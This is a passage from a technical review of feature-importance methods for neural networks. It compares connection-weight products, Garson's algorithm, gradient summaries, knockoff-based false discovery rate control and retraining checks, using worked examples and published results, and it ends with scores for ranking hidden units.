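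The connection weights method reached an average similarity of 0.92. The other methods scored between 0.28 and 0.74, and Garson's algorithm, then the most common method in ecology, scored lowest. Only the connection weights method consistently ranked all the inputs correctly. The others identified only the first few important inputs or none.

Researchers in fields far from ecology have also used the result. *Estimating How Sounds Modulate Orientation Representation in the Primary Visual Cortex*, a neuroscience study, justifies its use of the method in almost the same words as the 2004 abstract. *Exploring machine learning strategies for predicting cardiovascular disease risk factors* calls the method reliable and applies it to gene activity, but adds that no method is a gold standard.

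The 2004 result is compatible with the worked network, in which the connection weights method reversed the correct order, if the simulated relationships were simple. Olden and colleagues' abstract describes them only as "defined (and consequently known)", but a similarity of 0.92 is about what we would expect from linear relationships.

### Why linear data suit signed sums

When the target is linear, a well-trained network is close to linear too. Its hidden units then respond on the same examples, and opposite effects through different units really do offset each other. Take inputs between −3 and 3 and the network

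$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 3x_3 + 20) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 3x_3 + 20).$$

Both units are always on, so $y = 2x_1 + 40$ and $x_3$ has no effect. The connection weights method gives $x_1$ and $x_3$ scores of 2 and 0, their exact coefficients. Both forms of Garson's algorithm give $x_3$ 75% of the importance, because they add the sizes of two effects that cancel. If trained networks often contain pairs like this, Garson's algorithm would do badly on linear data even when the networks predict well.

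Relationships that always rise or always fall (monotone relationships) are less safe. With $\sigma$ for the sigmoid and both inputs spread evenly between −3 and 3, consider

$$y = \sigma(10x_1) + 3\,\sigma(x_2).$$

The first term is a steep step of height 1, and the second rises gently by 2.7. They contribute variances of 0.23 and 0.89, so $x_2$ matters more, but the connection weights method scores $x_1$ at 10 and $x_2$ at 3. Its signed sum reflects the steepness of the step, even though very few examples fall on the steep part. The mean gradient is 0.17 for $x_1$ and 0.45 for $x_2$, which ranks the two inputs correctly.

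So a linear simulation would fully reconcile the 2004 result with the counterexamples, but a monotone one would do so only if its curves also had similar shapes.

### A target that rises on both sides

Pizarroso and colleagues simulated a target, $x_1^2 - 0.5\,x_2$ plus noise, that isn't monotone in $x_1$. All three inputs follow a standard normal distribution, so $x_1$ contributes a variance of 2, $x_2$ contributes 0.25, and the third input contributes nothing. A good score should therefore put $x_1$ well ahead. As we saw, the root-mean-square gradient does this, although the mean gradient for $x_1$ is about zero.

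We can work out what the connection weights method would do here without training a network. If we flip the sign of every weight that leaves $x_1$ in any network fitted to these data, the new network treats $x_1$ as the old one treated $-x_1$. The two networks fit equally well, because the target depends on $x_1$ only through its square, and positive and negative values of $x_1$ are equally common. But their scores for $x_1$ have the same size and opposite signs. Training is about equally likely to produce either network, because random starting weights are as likely to be positive as negative.

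Over many training runs, the scores for $x_1$ would therefore centre on zero, like those for the useless $x_3$, while $x_2$ should get a negative score nearly every time. A median over many networks, like the one Kiran and colleagues report, would rank $x_1$, the most important input, tied for last with $x_3$. A single run could give $x_1$ a large score, but its sign would be random.

The gradient summaries are more stable. Pizarroso and colleagues trained 50 networks at each of three sizes (1, 10 and 20 hidden units), starting each network from different random weights. Once a network had enough units to predict well, the summaries barely changed between runs. Pizarroso and colleagues say that Olden's method, by contrast, depends heavily on the network's structure and starting weights.

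### Irrelevant inputs with the largest scores

Linear data don't guarantee good scores either, if the network has more inputs and hidden units than it needs. Kingston and colleagues' artificial series is linear, but the scores before and after they removed inputs with Olden and Jackson's randomisation test look very different:

| Steps back | True coefficient | Pruned network | Network with all 15 inputs |
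|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.315 | 0.871 |
| 4 | −0.6 | −0.680 | −1.344 |
| 9 | −0.5 | −0.555 | −0.987 |
| 12 | 0 | removed | 3.498 |
| 13 | 0 | removed | 3.530 |

The pruned network recovers the coefficients closely, but it has no hidden units, so each input's score is its single weight and there is nothing to multiply. The match shows that the test found the right inputs and structure, but not that weight products describe a network with hidden units. The test succeeded with both training algorithms that Kingston and colleagues tried, after four rounds with a global search and seven with ordinary backpropagation.

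The network with all 15 inputs has two hidden units and an error of about 0.54, about the same as the pruned network's. Kingston and colleagues conclude from its scores that it learned a wrong relationship from chance patterns in the data, and that its good predictions hid the mistake. But the network may have learned roughly the right relationship, in which case the scores don't accurately reflect what it learned.

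The published numbers favour the second reading. If the 15 scores were the network's real slopes, its predictions would vary about 6.5 times as much as the series itself, and its error could not have been 0.54. We can calculate this variation because the formula for the series determines how strongly values at different distances are correlated.

Perhaps the real slopes are all smaller than the scores by the same factor, which would leave the ranking intact. That doesn't work either. Even with the best possible factor, a linear prediction in these proportions would have a typical error of about 0.90 standard deviations of the series. (The noise in the series has a standard deviation of 1, so an error of 0.54 only makes sense if Kingston and colleagues rescaled the data. If they rescaled the series to a standard deviation of 1, the noise would shrink to 0.58, close to the errors they report.)

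They also plotted the predictions of both networks and found that the curves almost coincided. If the larger network had relied mainly on the values 12 and 13 steps back, its curve should have looked different. I suspect one of its hidden units had large weights but was close to its maximum or minimum most of the time, like the dominant unit in the dye network. The larger network probably also picked up some chance patterns, since it had 12 inputs it didn't need, and its mean gradients would show how much.

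The randomisation test can still work with such a misleading score, as long as relevant inputs get larger scores than they do in networks trained on shuffled targets. Those networks can also produce large scores by chance, so a score of 3.5 isn't necessarily significant.

### Randomising the inputs instead

Kemp, Zaradic and Hansen (2007), in *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance*, used a version of the shuffling test that randomises inputs instead of targets. They tried it on simulated data with linear, nonlinear and collinear (strongly correlated) relationships, and repeated it on many networks. It ranked the inputs correctly on every dataset and did at least as well as the connection weights method.

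The mathematics would lead us to expect this for the nonlinear data, since the randomisation method uses the network's predictions and doesn't depend on how the weights produce them. The success on collinear data is more surprising, because Hooker and Mentch found that shuffling overstated the importance of correlated inputs in neural networks, even when the target was linear. The results may differ because the correlations differed in strength or because the teams defined the correct ranking differently.

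Both ecological tests also warrant caution because each team designed the simulation in which its method came out best. Olden had helped develop the connection weights method, and Kemp and colleagues were proposing their own.

### Decoys inside the network

A stricter way to judge a score is to give every input a decoy, called a knockoff, and see which of the two scores higher. A knockoff is a synthetic input with the real input's distribution and its correlations with the other inputs, but no additional information about the target. More exactly, swapping any set of inputs with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution unchanged, and the knockoffs must be independent of the target given the real inputs.

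For the gas network, a knockoff of the number of people at home would be an invented series that varies like the real one and has the same relation to the weather. For the two identical thermometers, the swapping rule requires a knockoff of the first to always match the second, so it must equal the first. Neither thermometer can rank above its knockoff, which is correct if the question is whether either one adds information to the other.

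Lu, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *DeepPINK*, combined knockoffs with weight products. Their network begins with an extra layer in which each input and its knockoff feed a single unit, through weights $z_j$ and $\tilde z_j$ that start out equal. The rest of the network sees only the outputs of these paired units. Let $m_j$ be the signed sum of weight products from paired unit $j$ to the final output. The input's score is $z_j m_j$, the knockoff's is $\tilde z_j m_j$, and the method compares their squares:

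$$D_j = (z_j m_j)^2 - (\tilde z_j m_j)^2 = m_j^2\,(z_j^2 - \tilde z_j^2).$$

An input with a large positive $D_j$ has clearly beaten its knockoff. To decide how large is large enough, the user sets a target $q$ for the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected inputs that are irrelevant. The method then selects every input with $D_j \ge t$, where $t$ is the smallest threshold that satisfies

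$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : D_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : D_j \ge t\}} \le q.$$

If ten inputs have $D_j \ge t$ and one has $D_j \le -t$, the ratio is 2/10, which meets a target of 0.2.

The rule works because an irrelevant input and its knockoff are interchangeable, so $D_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of inputs with $D_j$ below $-t$ therefore estimates how many irrelevant inputs have $D_j$ above $t$.

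### What the guarantee requires

This argument requires valid knockoffs and a $D_j$ that changes sign when the input and its knockoff trade places, but it doesn't require the scores to rank the inputs correctly. DeepPINK's formula shows how little the guarantee depends on weight products. Because the factor $m_j^2$ can't be negative, the weights $z_j$ and $\tilde z_j$ alone determine whether the input or its knockoff scores higher. We could set every $m_j$ to 1, and the guarantee would still hold.

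We could even give each $D_j$ a random size and choose its sign by tossing a coin. Positive and negative values would then be about equally common, so the ratio would usually stay near 1 and the method would usually select nothing. The false discovery rate would stay below the target, but the method would be useless. *SelectPFN* (2026) makes the general point that validity doesn't depend on the model, but power, the share of relevant inputs that a method finds, depends entirely on the score.

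So we can learn something about weight products from DeepPINK's power, but not from its guarantee. Lu and colleagues simulated 1,000 examples with 50 to 3,000 inputs. Thirty inputs were relevant in the linear tests and ten in the nonlinear tests, where the target was half the cube of a weighted sum of those ten, plus noise. They aimed for a false discovery rate of 0.2. For comparison, they also fed the inputs and knockoffs into a plain network without the paired layer and scored them similarly, by multiplying weights.

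| Inputs | DeepPINK, linear | Plain network, linear | DeepPINK, cubic | Plain network, cubic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 / 0.046 | 1 / 0.15 | 0.98 / 0.13 | 0.89 / 0.17 |
| 400 | 0.97 / 0.022 | 0.95 / 0.29 | 1 / 0.022 | 0 / 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 / 0.023 | 0.40 / 0.007 | 1 / 0.065 | 0.16 / 0.037 |
| 3,000 | 0.97 / 0.046 | 0.43 / 0.11 | 1 / 0.051 | 0.31 / 0.046 |

Each cell gives the power, then the false discovery rate. DeepPINK found nearly all the relevant inputs at every size, with few false selections. The plain network often found less than half of them, and with 400 inputs and a cubic target it found none. Since both methods multiply weights, the products can't explain DeepPINK's success. Lu and colleagues credit the paired layer, which makes each input compete directly with its own knockoff. (The plain network's rate of 0.29 exceeds the target, but it is an average of only 20 repetitions,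 and Lu and colleagues had to estimate the correlations they used to build the knockoffs.)

The cubic target is also a gentle test of nonlinearity. If $s = \sum_i \beta_i x_i$ is the weighted sum, the gradient of $\tfrac12 s^3$ is

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i} = \tfrac32\,s^2\,\beta_i.$$

The inputs' gradients are in the same proportions on every example and never change sign. To fit this target, a network doesn't need one unit for cold days and another for hot days, or an input that matters only in rare cases, which are the situations where weight products fail.

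Even on targets of this kind, DeepPINK can do much worse. Xing and colleagues tested it at a target rate of 0.1 on three curves that never fall, $s + \sin s$, $0.5s^3$ and $0.1s^5$. Its power was 0.80 to 0.90 on the first, which is nearly linear, but 0.31 to 0.59 on the cubic and 0.05 to 0.46 on the fifth power. In the worst case, nearly half of the selected inputs were irrelevant.

The cubic curve is the same one Lu and colleagues used. With 2,000 inputs, 1,000 examples and the same kind of correlations, DeepPINK's power was 1 in their test and 0.32 in Xing and colleagues' test. The stricter target rate explains part of the gap. Another likely reason is that Lu and colleagues gave all relevant inputs coefficients of the same size, whereas Xing and colleagues varied the inputs' strength, at least in their linear tests, so some were hard to detect.

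Xing and colleagues offer an alternative that also uses signed weight products but replaces the knockoffs. They split each input into two noisy copies, $x_j + c_j\varepsilon$ and $x_j - c_j\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise and $c_j$ sets its strength. Let $C_j^+$ and $C_j^-$ be the connection weights scores of the copies. The input's statistic is

$$|C_j^+ + C_j^-| - |C_j^+ - C_j^-|.$$

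If the input is relevant, the network should give both copies similar weights so that the noise cancels, which makes the statistic large and positive. If the input is irrelevant, the two scores are unrelated and the statistic is equally likely to be positive or negative.

One version of this method had power between 0.74 and 0.88 on all three curves, with false discovery rates below 0.1. Weight products can therefore separate relevant from irrelevant inputs on rising curves if they are compared well. However, Xing and colleagues' proof covers only linear models, and in a linear test with strong correlations and 2,000 inputs, another version had a false discovery rate of 0.33.

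They also ran a test with realistic inputs, genetic markers from 292 tomato varieties, and a simulated output. The markers take only the values 0, 1 and 2, so they don't fit the normal distribution that DeepPINK assumes when it builds its knockoffs. With 500 markers and a target false discovery rate of 0.2, their best version found 96% of the relevant markers and DeepPINK found 40%. With 2,000 markers, both methods exceeded the target rate, at 0.30 and 0.24.

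### What newer methods measure

Recent work mostly keeps the idea of an error guarantee and changes the score. Zou and Tian (2026) object in *GRIP2* that DeepPINK's scores depend on weights deep inside a nonlinear network, whose sizes may not reflect relevance. Their method scores an input using only the weights that leave it, by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. It doesn't multiply them by later weights, so effects of opposite sign can't cancel.

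Rescaling hidden units would normally make such a score arbitrary, so Zou and Tian penalise large weights in the later layers. They also penalise the first layer's weights, which pushes those of unneeded inputs towards zero. In their simulations, they change the strength and shape of this first-layer penalty every 25 training steps. The final score is the average over all these settings. A relevant input should keep its weights under most settings, and an irrelevant one only occasionally.

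Zou and Tian tested the method on 20,000 examples with 500 correlated inputs and a target that was the sine of a weighted sum, plus noise. They report that it kept high power where strong correlations and noise hampered other methods. They also question comparing gradients or SHAP values calculated after training with those of knockoffs, because such scores can vary between networks that predict equally well.

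Sawaya (2025), in *Provable FDR Control for Deep Feature Selection*, also proves a guarantee for gradients. The method adds up each input's gradient over all the examples. When there are many inputs, the suitably scaled sum for an irrelevant input approximately follows a normal distribution centred on zero. Splitting the data and combining the results then keeps the false discovery rate near its target, without knockoffs. The proof covers networks of any depth and holds at any fixed point in training, even before the network has finished learning.

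The guarantee depends on a strong assumption about the inputs. Their distribution must look the same after any rotation that leaves the relevant directions in place, which rules out some kinds of correlation and inputs that take only a few values. The proof also doesn't cover power, as Sawaya acknowledges. For example, with the target $x_1^2 - 0.5\,x_2$, the gradients for $x_1$ add up to about zero, so the method would probably miss the most important input. The guarantee would still hold, because leaving out a relevant input isn't a false discovery.

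*Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks* (Liao, Shi and Xie, 2026) still uses weight products in one of the two scores it compares. The first score finds the strongest penalty at which each weight leaving an input stays nonzero, then adds up these penalties. The second multiplies that total by the signed weight product through the whole network. The simulations used 100 inputs, a yes-or-no outcome and a target false discovery rate of 0.1.

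With normally distributed inputs and one hidden layer, including the weight product in the score raised the power from 0.32–0.50 to 0.66–0.94. It also raised the false discovery rate from at most 0.09 to 0.11–0.15. But when Liao and colleagues trained each network ten times and kept the inputs selected in at least half of the runs, the score without the weight product had the higher power, at 0.79–1.00 compared with 0.40–0.80. The weight products apparently led to different selections in different runs, which fits their dependence on the starting weights.

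Liao and colleagues also report a poor result for DeepPINK, with a power of 0.03 and a false discovery rate of 0.67. These figures come from a single list of three selected inputs, only one of which was relevant. DeepPINK's original rule could not have produced this list, because with a target false discovery rate of 0.1, the 1 in the rule's numerator means it must select at least ten inputs or none. The formula Liao and colleagues print for their own methods leaves out the 1. They probably used the same looser rule for DeepPINK, so the comparison is only weak evidence about the original method.

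## Tests on real data: retraining and comparison with other methods

With real data, nobody knows how much each input matters, so researchers check importance scores indirectly. They retrain the network to see whether the ranking changes, compare the ranking with those from other methods, or retrain the network without the lowest-ranked inputs to see whether it still predicts well.

These checks are better at exposing a bad score than at confirming a good one. An alphabetical ranking of the inputs would stay the same after every retraining, and two methods with the same flaw can agree perfectly. A bad score is less likely to pass the test of retrained accuracy by chance, but that test covers only how the inputs affect accuracy. A score can do badly on it and still correctly describe how the network's predictions change as its inputs change.

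### Fifty networks for one bus survey

De Oña and Garrido (2014), in *Extracting the contribution of independent variables in neural network models*, trained networks to predict how bus passengers in Granada, Spain, rated the service overall. The inputs were the passengers' ratings of twelve aspects of the service, such as frequency, speed and cleanliness, from 858 interviews. De Oña and Garrido trained 50 networks of each size from 1 to 30 hidden units, 1,500 in total. Networks with six hidden units had the lowest average error, so they analysed those 50, which differed only in their random starting weights.

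Four methods scored the inputs: the connection weights method, a summary of the gradient, and two methods that use only the network's predictions. The perturb method adds noise to one input and measures how much the predictions change. The profile method varies one input across its whole range, with the others fixed, and measures how much the prediction changes.

Most of the trained networks had an average error below 5%, but the rankings varied greatly from one network to the next. Frequency's importance stayed above 70% with the profile method and above 55% with the perturb method. With connection weights, and especially with gradients, any input could score anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on the starting weights.

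De Oña and Garrido then averaged each input's scores over the 50 networks. The table gives some of the averages as percentages of the top input's score:

| Input | Profile | Perturb | Connection weights | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Speed | 78 | 64 | 76 | 73 |
| Information | 64 | 43 | 67 | 71 |
| Proximity | 60 | 23 | 55 | 58 |
| Accessibility | 17 | 8 | 15 | 37 |
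| Cleanliness | 3 | 7 | 27 | 44 |

All four methods now have the same top three inputs. Across all twelve inputs, the rank correlations between methods range from 0.90 to 0.98, and the highest is between the connection weights and profile methods.

The percentages still differ a lot. Cleanliness is almost irrelevant by the profile method but nearly half as important as frequency by the gradients. De Oña and Garrido suggest asking an expert which method comes closest to the expected results. That may be sensible in practice, but if a method is chosen because its scores match the expert's expectations, those scores can't be used as evidence that the expectations are right.

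They also compare their ranking with studies that used other techniques, and report that frequency, speed, punctuality and proximity are most important in both. Their own averages only loosely match this, since all four methods rank information above punctuality and proximity. One of the other studies also analysed the same survey, so it isn't an independent check.

### Accurate networks with different gradients

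The Granada result seems to contradict Pizarroso and colleagues, who found that their gradient summaries barely changed over 50 random starts once the networks predicted well. In Granada, the gradients varied more than any other score, and de Oña and Garrido recommend them least.

Pizarroso and colleagues modelled their test on Beck's test of the connection weights method in *NeuralNetTools* (2018). They ran it only for the gradient summaries, so, unlike de Oña and Garrido, they didn't compare the two scores on the same networks.

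Citing Beck, Pizarroso and colleagues argue that if a network predicts precisely enough, its gradients will be the same whatever its structure and starting weights. This isn't true in general. In cold weather, the gas network computes $8.2 - 0.25x_1 - 0.25x_2 + 0.4x_3$. Because the two thermometers always agree, every network of the form

$$y = 8.2 - 0.5\,a\,x_1 - 0.5\,(1-a)\,x_2 + 0.4\,x_3$$

makes the same predictions, for any number $a$. With $a = 0.9$, the gradients for the thermometers are −0.45 and −0.05. With $a = 3$, they are −1.5 and 1. Perfect accuracy fixes only their sum.

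Pizarroso and colleagues' simulated inputs were independent, and noise made up less than half a percent of the target's variance, so networks that fit the data well could differ little in their slopes. With survey ratings, the slopes can differ much more. Passengers who like the service probably rate every aspect of it highly, and de Oña and Garrido mention correlations between their inputs. When ratings are correlated, a network can rely more on one and less on another with little loss of accuracy.

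Scores based only on a network's predictions can be more stable. Wang and colleagues reported that their clamping technique, which holds an input at a fixed value, produced much the same ranking on several real problems when they changed the network's architecture, the training settings or the subset of the data. They ran the same tests on the weight product technique for comparison.

Wang and colleagues took the stability as evidence that clamping's rankings reflect the data rather than a particular network. But the rankings could also be stable because the choice of fixed value affects every network in the same way. In the worked network, fixing $x_2$ at its mean exaggerated its importance relative to $x_3$, and it would do the same in any other network that computed the same function.

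### What averaging repairs

We can split an input's score in network $m$ into two parts:

$$C_i^{(m)} = c_i + e_i^{(m)}.$$

Here $c_i$ is the average score over all possible starting weights, and $e_i^{(m)}$ is the random deviation in training run $m$. If $e_i^{(m)}$ has a standard deviation of $s_i$, the mean over $M$ independent runs has a standard deviation of $s_i/\sqrt{M}$. Averaging 50 networks therefore shrinks the random part to about a seventh of its size. It doesn't change $c_i$, so the averaged ranking is right only if the values of $c_i$ are in the right order.

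For the connection weights method, the average has an exact meaning when the networks have linear outputs. Suppose we place $M$ networks side by side and average their predictions. The result is one wide network whose output weights are the old ones divided by $M$, and its score for input $i$ is

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_h w_{ih}^{(m)}\,\frac{v_h^{(m)}}{M} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} C_i^{(m)}.$$

Averaging the scores is the same as applying the method once to a larger network. The larger network usually predicts better and depends less on chance, but the method still ignores the network's biases and activation functions.

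Some errors will therefore remain however many networks are averaged. In the earlier example of a steep sigmoid step and a gentle one, accurate networks all need large weights to reproduce the steep step, so they are all likely to overrate the same input. They are also likely to overrate suppressor variables like the second brain sensor, because 50 good models will all give that sensor a large weight.

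Averaging can even hide an important input. With a target like $x_1^2$, the scores for $x_1$ cancel over many networks. Averaging the sizes of the scores avoids this, but then random deviations no longer cancel either. If a useless input's scores follow a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation $s$, their average size approaches about $0.8\,s$, rather than zero, as we train more networks.

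The order of the steps may explain part of the disagreement about cleanliness in Granada. For the profile method, de Oña and Garrido averaged the 50 curves, then measured the height of the average curve. Opposite slopes in different networks could cancel out in the average, which may be why cleanliness fell to 3%.

Raw scores from different networks aren't on a common scale, so if we average them, a network with unusually large weights can dominate the result. Converting the scores to ranks or percentages within each network would prevent this, but would also discard real differences in size.

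Changing only the starting weights does not test whether the ranking depends on the particular people in the sample. The 50 networks from Granada all learned from the same survey, so they could all pick up the same chance pattern. To test for that, researchers have to vary the data too, for example by drawing random samples of respondents with replacement (bootstrapping) and training a network on each.

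Larger networks have the same instability. In *Ensembling improves stability and power of feature selection for deep learning models*, Gyawali, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers from five random starts on two collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They ranked pixels with gradients and two other methods. The scores from different starts agreed poorly for both collections and all three methods, even though each set of scores came from the best model of its run.

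To reduce the variation between runs, they averaged the scores from every epoch (pass through the training data) of a run instead of using only the best model's scores. This improved the agreement between runs greatly on MNIST but only a little on CIFAR-10. All the epochs of a run share the same starting weights, so averaging them probably can't remove all the variation.

Gyawali and colleagues also found that scores were less stable for pixels with a weak signal and for pixels that correlated strongly with others. The first result follows partly from their definitions. They measured instability as the standard deviation of a pixel's score divided by the score's mean, and used the same mean to measure signal strength, so a small mean automatically raises the instability. The effect of correlation is easier to interpret and fits the example of the two thermometers.

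They warn that a feature can be "stable but inconsequential", so they also tested whether averaging helps find relevant inputs. They used knockoffs, the synthetic decoys described earlier, with a target false discovery rate of 0.2. The epoch with the lowest validation error often didn't give the best selection. Averaging the scores of many good models, from different epochs and training settings, consistently let them find a larger share of the relevant inputs.

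A control experiment can reveal some errors that averaging doesn't remove. *Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data* trains many copies of a network on real data and many on simulated control inputs, keeps only the networks that predict well, and tests which hidden nodes score differently between the two groups. If a node scores highly just because of its position in the network, it should score highly in both groups. The same comparison could work for inputs, but it wouldn't detect suppressor variables, because their large weights come from real structure in the data.

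### Agreement with other methods

Researchers comparing methods on real data have reached different conclusions about which is best. According to de Oña and Garrido's summary, Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek tested several methods on an ecological dataset in 2003 and judged gradients the best. Classical stepwise selection, which rebuilds the network while adding or removing one input at a time, came last. Sung, working with petroleum data in 1998, had preferred a method called fuzzy curves to both gradients and a removal test. De Oña and Garrido themselves preferred other methods to gradients. None of these studies had a known correct ranking of the inputs to check against, so we can't tell whether the best method really changed with the data or the researchers judged by different standards.

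Measures based on weights and gradients should agree somewhat, since the gradient contains the same products of weights. *Feature Saliency Measures*, a survey of both approaches, derives several mathematical relations between them.

Pizarroso and colleagues trained a network with five hidden units on the iris dataset, which contains petal and sepal measurements from three species of flower. They compared the scores for one output, the probability that a flower belongs to the species setosa. Scores from the connection weights method resembled the mean gradients, and scores from Garson's method resembled the root-mean-square gradients.

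The pairing makes sense, because opposite effects can cancel in the first two scores but not in the other two. For setosa, however, the difference hardly matters:

| Input | Mean gradient | Root-mean-square gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Petal length | −0.071 | 0.124 |
| Petal width | −0.068 | 0.118 |
| Sepal width | 0.031 | 0.059 |
| Sepal length | −0.013 | 0.030 |

Both columns give the same order by size. Setosa has the smallest petals, so a network can lower setosa's probability steadily as petals get larger. Versicolor would have been a harder test because its petals are between the other two species' in size. Its probability should rise and then fall as petals grow, so signed scores can cancel. The network's mean gradient for versicolor is −0.099 for petal length, which suggests that shorter petals make versicolor more likely. That is correct when the alternative is virginica but wrong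 when it is setosa.

A larger comparison comes from metabolomics, the study of small molecules in the body. *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* (Mendez, Broadhurst and Reinke, 2020) used 52 substances in urine to distinguish 43 people with gastric cancer from 40 healthy people. It compared a network with two sigmoid hidden units to partial least squares, the field's standard method, which compresses the inputs into a few weighted sums and fits a linear model to them.

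The connection weights scores correlated at 0.85 with the coefficients of the linear model. Garson's scores correlated at 0.75 with the importance scores usually used with partial least squares. Mendez and colleagues take these correlations as a sign that both weight-based methods are valid.

But the network was hardly better than the linear model. It assigned a higher risk to a patient than to a healthy person in the test data 90% of the time, compared with 89% for the linear model. The two models had probably learned similar, nearly linear functions, for which signed weight products should be close to the linear coefficients. So the correlation supports the connection weights method in a case where it is already expected to work mathematically, and where researchers could have used the linear coefficients instead.

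The correlation may be lower for Garson's algorithm because Mendez and colleagues used the cancelling form, which counts both hidden units equally, while the importance score for partial least squares gives more influence to the weighted sums that explain more of the target.

They also trained each model on 100 bootstrap samples and called an input significant if its 95% interval excluded zero. This gave 23 significant substances for the linear model and 25 for the network, with 17 on both lists. Two random lists of these lengths would share about 11, so the overlap is clearly better than chance. But about a quarter of the linear model's substances and a third of the network's don't appear on the other list. Mendez and colleagues suggest that these are probably false discoveries due to the small sample.

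They recommend the connection weights method with such intervals over Garson's algorithm, which has no statistically justified cut-off. The intervals account for variation from both the sample and the random starts. But a substance that signals disease at both unusually low and high levels could get positive scores in some networks and negative ones in others. Its interval would then include zero, no matter how useful the substance was.

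Another check is to compare the scores with findings from outside the dataset. *Exploring machine learning strategies for predicting cardiovascular disease risk factors* reports that genes with replicated links to blood pressure got relatively high connection weights scores. This is better evidence than agreement between two scores from the same network. But the genes researchers have already found are likely to have strong, simple associations with blood pressure, which many other scores would also pick up.

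### Choosing inputs and training again

The most substantial real-data evidence for using weights comes from a comparison of sixteen methods on seven classification problems, including credit approval, heart disease and diabetes. In *Influence of Weight-Decay Training in Input Selection Methods*, Fernández-Redondo and Hernández-Espinosa (2000) ranked the inputs with each method, removed them one by one, starting with the lowest-ranked, and trained at least ten new networks on each remaining set. They judged each method by the accuracy of its best set. If two sets did not differ significantly in accuracy, they chose the smaller one.

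| What the method measures | Places among the sixteen methods |
|---|---|
| Loss of accuracy when an input is fixed | 1st, joint 5th, 16th |
| Size of the weights leaving an input | 2nd, 3rd |
| Variance of the weights leaving an input | 4th, 15th |
| Contribution through weights in the whole network | joint 5th, 14th |
| Gradient | joint 5th, 8th, 9th, joint 10th (two methods) |
| Estimated error from deleting individual weights | joint 12th (two methods) |

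Both methods based on weight size did better than all five gradient methods. This favours weights, because the test used real data and didn't assume that either approach was correct. But these two methods use only the weights that leave an input and don't multiply them by later weights. The two methods closest to weight products, which follow an input's contribution through the whole network, had mixed results.

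Fixing an input also gave mixed results, finishing both first and last. On the credit problem, several methods found a single input that gave 88% accuracy on its own. The last-placed method reached only 76.9% with twelve inputs, so it must have discarded that input almost immediately. The details of removal tests matter, so it would be too simple to prefer them in general.

The test conditions favoured weight-based methods. Fernández-Redondo and Hernández-Espinosa scaled every input to run from 0 to 1 and averaged every score over ten networks. They call the scaling very important because an input's range affects its weights, a problem that *Normalization Influence* addresses by including each input's spread in weight-based scores. The averaging would have removed much of the random variation that de Oña and Garrido saw.

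Keeping accuracy high is easier than ranking every input correctly. A method only has to place the useful inputs above the useless ones, since the order within each group has little effect on the best set. On the diabetes problem, fourteen of the sixteen methods achieved between 76.2% and 77.3% accuracy, so quite different rankings could give nearly the same result.

The results also depended on the scoring rule, which put accuracy ahead of the number of inputs. On the credit problem, one of the weight-size methods reached 89.4% accuracy with eight inputs, so it ranked above the methods that reached 88% with one. Someone who had to pay for each measurement might well prefer the single input.

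Fernández-Redondo and Hernández-Espinosa also added a random, useless input to every problem. This was the only input whose correct rank they knew for certain, but they don't report where each method ranked it.

The main experiment repeated the comparison with weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small during training. On six of the seven problems, seven methods reached the same accuracy with the same number of inputs. They included four gradient methods, one based on the size of the weights and one that uses weights throughout the network. Without weight decay, their results had often differed. On one problem, the weight-size method had reached 70.6% with five inputs, while one of the gradient methods had reached 66.5% with eighteen.

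A likely explanation is that small weights keep sigmoid units in the nearly straight part of their curve, where gradients and weight products carry almost the same information.

But the agreement didn't improve the selections. With weight decay, the weight-size method did worse on four problems and better on two, and the whole-network method did worse on five and better on one. Overall, weight decay tended to help the worst methods and harm the best ones. Fernández-Redondo and Hernández-Espinosa advise against using it to select inputs.

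Another limitation of their procedure is that it calculates the ranking only once, from networks trained on all the inputs. If two inputs carry the same information, each may get a low score because the network divides its use of that information between them. In the gas network, the connection weights scores have sizes of 0.25 for each thermometer and 0.4 for the number of people. Removing inputs from the smallest score up would discard both thermometers before anything else and leave the network with no information about the weather. If we retrain after removing the first thermometer, the size of the other's score rises to 0.5, and the number of people becomes the next input to remove.

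*Performing Feature Selection with Multilayer Perceptrons (2008)* found that retraining before scoring was critical, although most published procedures skipped it. Retraining can take a lot of computation. If we choose each removal by training a new network without each remaining input in turn, going from 30 inputs to one takes 464 training runs, or 4,640 if we average over ten random starts.

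## Ranking hidden units: weights against behaviour

Engineers remove hidden units for the same reason they remove inputs, to get a smaller network that predicts just as well. Researchers who study how a network works also rank its units, to decide which ones to examine first. A hidden unit has no counterpart outside the network, so the causal question doesn't apply. The movement and accuracy questions still apply, and can have different answers.

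### Scores for a hidden unit

Some scores for hidden units use only weights, such as the total size of a unit's incoming weights, the size of its output weight, or the product of the two. Other scores use only the unit's behaviour, usually its average activation over a dataset. Engineers use both kinds on language models. *SPQ* (2026) scores units by their mean absolute or mean squared activation. *A Systematic Study of Compression Ordering for Large Language Models* (2025) combines average activation with the total size of the incoming weights and removes the lowest-scoring 30% of units in each layer.

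Multiplying a unit's activation by its output weight gives its contribution to the output, $v_h a_h$. Deeper networks need a more general version, gradient × activation:

$$a_h\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_h}.$$

With one hidden layer, the gradient here is $v_h$, so the two scores are the same. With more layers, gradient × activation only estimates the effect of removing the unit. Like gradient × input, it can overstate that effect because it leaves out biases, in this case the biases of later units.

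A removal test avoids this error but needs a separate run for every unit. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, a study of image classifiers, Zhang (2026) therefore multiplies the gradient by the difference between a unit's activation and its mean. This estimates the effect of fixing the unit at its mean, and one backward pass per example covers all the units.

The table shows these scores for the worked network, where one unit reads $x_1$ and is always off, two read $x_2$ and are on at different times, and one reads $x_3$ and is always on. All inputs lie between −3 and 3.

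| Score | Formula | $x_1$ unit | Each $x_2$ unit | $x_3$ unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
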